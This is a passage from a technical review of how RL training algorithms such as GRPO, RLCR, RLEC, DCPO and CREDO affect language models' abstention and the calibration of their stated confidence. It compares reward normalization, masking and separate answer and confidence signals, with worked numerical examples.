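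Such a test would also need to account for how much each model learns. Partial credit gives GRPO a signal in groups where every answer would otherwise score zero, so models trained for the same number of steps could reach different accuracies. ECE could then change even if average confidence stayed the same, as in Yaldiz and colleagues' results. Reporting average confidence and accuracy separately, using the same questions for every model, would show whether partial credit had changed the confidence or only the answers.

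## How the training algorithm can override the reward, and how separate signals help

The guarantees in the earlier sections, such as RLCR's, concern expected rewards, and they benefit users only if training finds the behaviour that earns the most. Training may fail to find it if the algorithm rescales the rewards or if the model never samples the highest-earning response.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

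GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the square root of their average squared distance from the average). The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that response.

The reward for stated confidence targets, described in the section on abstention, gives 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". In a group of eight replies, for example, six might abstain and two might be wrong.

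| Target t | Reward for a wrong answer | Advantages before dividing (abstain, wrong) | Advantages after dividing (abstain, wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1 | +0.25, −0.75 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 75% | −3 | +0.75, −2.25 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| 90% | −9 | +2.25, −6.75 | +0.58, −1.73 |

After the division, the penalty no longer matters. He and colleagues show that this happens in every group with only two different rewards. If a share ρ of the replies gets the higher reward, their advantage is √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the others' advantage is −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), whatever the two rewards are.

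Suppose that whenever the model answers a given question, it gives the same answer, and that a share p of such answers are right. Each mixed group then contains abstentions and either right answers or wrong ones, but not both. Without the division, answering has a positive average advantage when p exceeds t, as intended. With the division, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so answering has a positive average advantage when p exceeds 50%, and the model learns that threshold whatever target the prompt states.

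Groups that contain all three outcomes still carry some information about the target. In a group with two right answers, two wrong ones and four abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is 0 at a target of 50%, 0.33 at 75% and 0.49 at 90%. But such groups were rare in the training runs by He and colleagues, and became rarer over time.

Under plain right-or-wrong grading, the division does less harm because the reward has no target or penalty for it to remove. The division only changes how heavily each question counts. He et al. found almost the same accuracy with the division (58.5%) as without it (58.2%). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the average.

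### Training with stated targets

He and colleagues' method, RLEC, removes the division and phases in smaller rewards for high targets. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, with eight replies per question and targets between 0 and 90%. For comparison, they repeated the earlier failed method, which used standard GRPO. The model trained that way again abstained about equally often at every target.

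With RLEC, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight test sets. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. Putting the division back made the abstention rates for different targets nearly identical again. Sampling 16 replies per question instead of 8 did not fix the earlier method, although it roughly doubled the computation needed to generate replies.

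The model adjusted to the target but did not always meet it, reaching 81% when the target was 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions of which the model could answer only about 5%, accuracy on answered questions fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, compared with 39 for a model trained on correctness alone. He and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences between versions may be noise.

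Removing the division was not enough either. When He and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 1 − t from the start of training instead of phasing this factor in, the model again failed to distinguish the targets. They suggest that scaling from the start made the penalties for wrong answers at high targets too small.

### What changes with graded scores

Partial credit often gives a group more than two different rewards, and the division then preserves their relative spacing. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the normalized advantage unchanged. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that other changes to a continuous reward generally still affect the advantage.

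However, many groups on hard questions contain no fully right answer. If three of eight answers are half right and the other five are wrong, each half-right answer has an advantage of 1.29, whether its reward is 0.5 or 0.05. Three fully right answers in a group with five wrong ones would have the same advantage. Reducing the partial credit therefore doesn't weaken its effect in these groups.

Lowering the partial credit reduces the advantage of half-right replies once the group includes a fully right answer. Suppose one reply is fully right, three are half right and four are wrong. The half-right replies have an advantage of 0.54 if they earn 0.5 each, but only 0.10 if they earn 0.25. A trainer who lowers the credit to discourage half-right answers will therefore succeed mainly on questions the model can already solve.

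*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar problem for models that act as agents. When every attempt in a group fails, a small graded bonus can determine the whole update. As long as the bonus varies more than the other parts of the reward, reducing its weight has no effect. Giving the confidence penalty a small weight to repair RLCR has the same problem. If all eight answers get the same score, only the penalty varies, and the division restores it to full strength.

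Graded scores can also be noisy. If a judge gives eight equally good replies scores between 0.70 and 0.72, the division makes these small differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

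*From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026) reports a related problem in small biomedical text classifiers. Deka trained them with ordinary cross-entropy plus updates from sampled proper scores, which the algorithm divided by the spread of rewards across the batch. They scored 2.5 to 3.0 points lower than classifiers trained on cross-entropy alone. Most of the gap disappeared when Deka removed the division and compared each sample with the average of the others.

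One argument for keeping the division is that it can help training converge, since *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it as an automatic adjustment of the step size. But an adjustment that differs between groups can also change where training ends up. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied rewards that depend on the other replies in the group, such as a diversity bonus. With these rewards, the division moved the answer probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19.

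### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

The division can cause overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and four of eight replies put it at 70% and the other four at 80%. Under the Brier score, the 80% replies score better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
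|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of stating 80%, before dividing | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Advantage of stating 80%, after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Before the division, the large loss when the event doesn't happen outweighs the more frequent small gains, so training favours 70%. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so only their frequency matters. This creates the same incentive as giving a point to whichever forecaster scores better, which rewards exaggeration, as described in the section on scoring rules.

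Bereket and Leskovec demonstrated the effect in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* with a simulated model that chose a probability from 1 to 99% for each of 20 kinds of event and received the log score. With standard GRPO, the model learned to state 1% for every event less than 50% likely and 99% for every event more than 50% likely. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated.

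They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from a biology experiment. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, while accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%). Training with PPO, which doesn't divide by the group's spread, also produced a well-calibrated model. They trained only with the log score, but calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found a similar bias.

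The argument also applies to a model's confidence in its own answer when all the replies in a group give the same answer, because they are then all right or all wrong. With graded scores, the division favours whichever of two confidence reports is more often closer to the score, which pulls reports towards the median score. For the canal answer, which is half right with probability 0.7 and fully right otherwise, the division would favour a report of 50% over the honest report of 65%, the expected score. A squared penalty would then have the same effect as a penalty on plain distance. This result comes from a short derivation for groups with two different reports, and none of these experiments tested it.

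### Too few confidence values to choose from

Removing the division doesn't help if the model never states the right confidence. In September 2026, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined responses from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even most wrong answers came with high confidence.

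The paper proves that rarely stated confidence values get only a small push, as in the simplified training model from the background section. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 90% confidence in 98% of its replies and 30% in the other 2%. Under the Brier score, the push towards 30% is 0.007. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.09, about thirteen times as strong. With the 98%/2% split, about 85% of groups of eight replies would contain none at 30%, so those groups would give the model no information about that value.

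Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE, but AUROC did not rise during training. The model could lower its average confidence by moving between a few common values without learning which answers deserved less confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. RLCR still helped somewhat in telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since AUROC across eight mathematics test sets was 0.82 after training, compared with 0.72 for the untrained model.

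Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (0 or 1). If 40% of the responses are right, the targets are 70% for right responses and 20% for wrong ones. They then choose equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model practises stating the whole range. It learns to state its confidence from all the examples, but learns the reasoning and the answer only from the right ones.

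Starting RLCR from this model reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.14 to 0.09 and raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86. On general questions unlike the training data, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on those general questions from 0.66 to 0.61, so reinforcement learning was still needed to better separate right answers from wrong ones.

Another study from that month, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, counted how many confidence thresholds a user could set to decide which answers to accept. Models trained with GRPO, RLCR or separate rewards offered only 10 to 22 thresholds. Similarly, He and colleagues found that their RLCR model wrote confidences with only one decimal place, such as 0.7, although the prompt allowed more.

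Rounding an honest probability to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier loss, so coarse values do little harm in themselves. The harm comes from giving right and wrong answers the same value. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that the model's probabilities for the digits it might write still contained some of the information missing from its written values. Averaging over those digits, instead of using the one the model wrote, raised the GRPO model's AUROC on mathematics from 0.78 to 0.86 without retraining, but hardly changed ECE.

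### Training the answer and the confidence separately

In RLCR, a single reward affects every word of the response. A trainer can instead calculate one advantage from the score for the model's answer and another from the score for its stated confidence, and apply each only to the words it concerns. Researchers call this masking because each update ignores the other part of the response. Masking explains why, in Damani and colleagues' experiment, the model remained accurate when the Brier reward applied only to the confidence part.

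Masking also removes the preference for half marks. In the earlier example, the half-mark bonus favoured a program certain to pass half its tests over a riskier one with a higher expected score. With separate signals, the answer's reward is its score, so the riskier program has the higher expected reward, 0.6 against 0.5. The bonus remains in the confidence reward, but that reward no longer affects which program the model writes. For the same reason, a trainer can use the log score, or a separate confidence for each rubric criterion, without rewarding answers for being easy to predict.

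Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B in this way with a method called DCPO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The answer part gets a right-or-wrong reward. The confidence part gets a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines whether that answer was right with the share of right answers in the group.

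The argument for separating the accuracy and calibration signals is a proof that their updates conflict when a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to come with higher confidence. In that case, making right answers more common also makes high confidence more common. The proof concerns the direction of individual updates, so it is compatible with RLCR's proof that a single policy can be best for both goals.

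On five mathematics test sets, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.13. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.26. On programming problems, DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy (51.5% against 51.4%) and reduced ECE from 0.29 to 0.18.

Two other groups later compared the same methods, also using Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then ECE. The groups used different test sets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

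| Study | Correctness only | RLCR (joint reward) | DCPO (separate rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 | 64.7%, 0.12 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |

DCPO was about four points more accurate than RLCR in two of the studies and slightly less accurate in the third. Its calibration was a little better in two and worse in one. The benefit also depends on how much the joint reward lowers accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026) found in *RL-ARC* that RLCR was less accurate on mathematics than correctness-only training, by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

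DCPO's mixed calibration results may have to do with its confidence formula, which the separation doesn't correct. The formula scores a confidence report by its plain distance from a target. Suppose the target gives equal weight to whether the answer is right and to the group's share of right answers. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right and the group's share is also 70%, the target is 85% when the answer is right and 35% when it is wrong. Plain distance then favours a report of 85%, the median target, whereas squared distance would favour 70%, the mean. Ma and colleagues also divide each part's reward by its own standard deviation, which could add the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found.

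*GDPO* (2026) separates the rewards less completely. It divides each reward by its own spread before adding them, so different combinations of rewards no longer produce identical advantages. But the sum still applies to the whole response, so a confidence reward would still influence the answer. Dividing the rewards separately also changes their relative weights from group to group, while RLCR's guarantee requires the correctness reward to be large enough everywhere.

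### Separate stages for long answers

Long answers contain many claims, each with its own chance of being right. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, report that a joint reward pushed their model towards high confidence in every claim. Its responses also differed so much in content that the reward mostly reflected which claims they made rather than how well the confidence fitted those claims.

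They therefore trained the confidence first. Another language model corrected the confidence numbers in a response and the reasoning behind them but left the claims unchanged, so the two versions differed only in how they handled confidence. The model being trained then learned to prefer the corrected version.

In the next stage, Liu and Wang trained the claims with GRPO and masked the words about confidence. A correct claim added 0.4 to the reward and a wrong one subtracted 0.6, so including a claim raised the expected reward only if it had more than a 60% chance of being correct. This is the abstention rule with a target of 60%, applied to each claim.

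On biographies, training the confidence reports reduced ECE from 0.44 to 0.20. After the next stage, ECE was 0.19, while the share of correct claims had risen from 64.7% to 65.9%. The masking seems to have protected calibration, although the claims changed too little to test this well. The untrained model had an ECE of 0.12 on the same task, so the full procedure improved factual accuracy but not calibration.

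### Reading the confidence from a trained output

Masking still relies on the model to write a useful range of numbers. CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoids this by calculating confidence from word probabilities. It reserves two special words in the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. After the model writes its answer and an analysis of the answer's reliability, a program reads the probabilities of the two words. The confidence is the probability of the "high" word divided by the sum of both probabilities.

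This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly. If the readout is 0.90 and the target is 0.30, the squared error determines the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters. The model doesn't first have to produce a reply with 30% confidence by chance, and the update doesn't pass through GRPO's division. Masked GRPO updates still train the answer and the written analysis.

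In one run on mathematics, CREDO reached 75% accuracy with an ECE of about 0.09, better than all three methods in the last row of the table above. It had 372 usable thresholds on mathematics and 932 on programming. When the researchers kept only the most confident half of the mathematics answers, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.8% for DCPO. Without direct training of the readout, calibration was much worse. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) combines the same kind of readout with separate updates, so that one model can take another's confidence into account.

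CREDO's target also mixes the answer's own result with the group's accuracy. With squared error, this gives the right average confidence for each question but pulls the confidence for individual answers towards that average. For example, suppose the two parts have equal weight, groups have eight answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on a question. For an answer the model knows is right, the readout with the lowest expected error is then about 87% instead of 100%. Dropping the group's accuracy from the target removes this distortion but makes the target noisier.

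The method also gives more weight to answers whose results are further from the model's confidence, which partly reconnects the two signals. When the model is 60% confident, a failure is further from that confidence than a success, so it counts more. With graded scores, this weighting could favour safe answers again, and a trainer would need to check for that. The researchers call graded rewards a natural next step, since the readout can learn to predict any score between 0 and 1.

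### What separation leaves in place

Separate signals don't change which answer earns the most credit. In the side-effect example, plain-distance credit still favours "six" over the likelier "none". If the confidence reward uses the same graded score, the reported confidence still means the expected score, not the chance of being right. Avoiding the hedged answer requires a different answer grader.

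Separate signals let the trainer score confidence against something other than the answer's credit. The two-part canal answer can earn its half mark while the confidence reward depends only on whether the whole answer is right, so the best report is 30%. Combining these two scores in a joint reward would still distort the model's choice of answer. The program that is certain to pass half its tests is also certain not to pass all of them, so the model can easily report the right confidence for it. That program would earn 0.50 on average, compared with 0.36 for the program with the higher expected test score.

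The answer and the confidence report also come from the same model, so training on the confidence report changes parameters that help produce the answer, even if no confidence reward applies to the answer's words. If the model writes its confidence analysis before the answer, changes that training makes to the analysis can also change the answer.

Masking separates the words by their position in the response, so it doesn't cover expressions of confidence inside the answer. If a judge gives lower scores to answers that contain "I believe", training will still remove the phrase, even when the model honestly reports 30% confidence after the answer.
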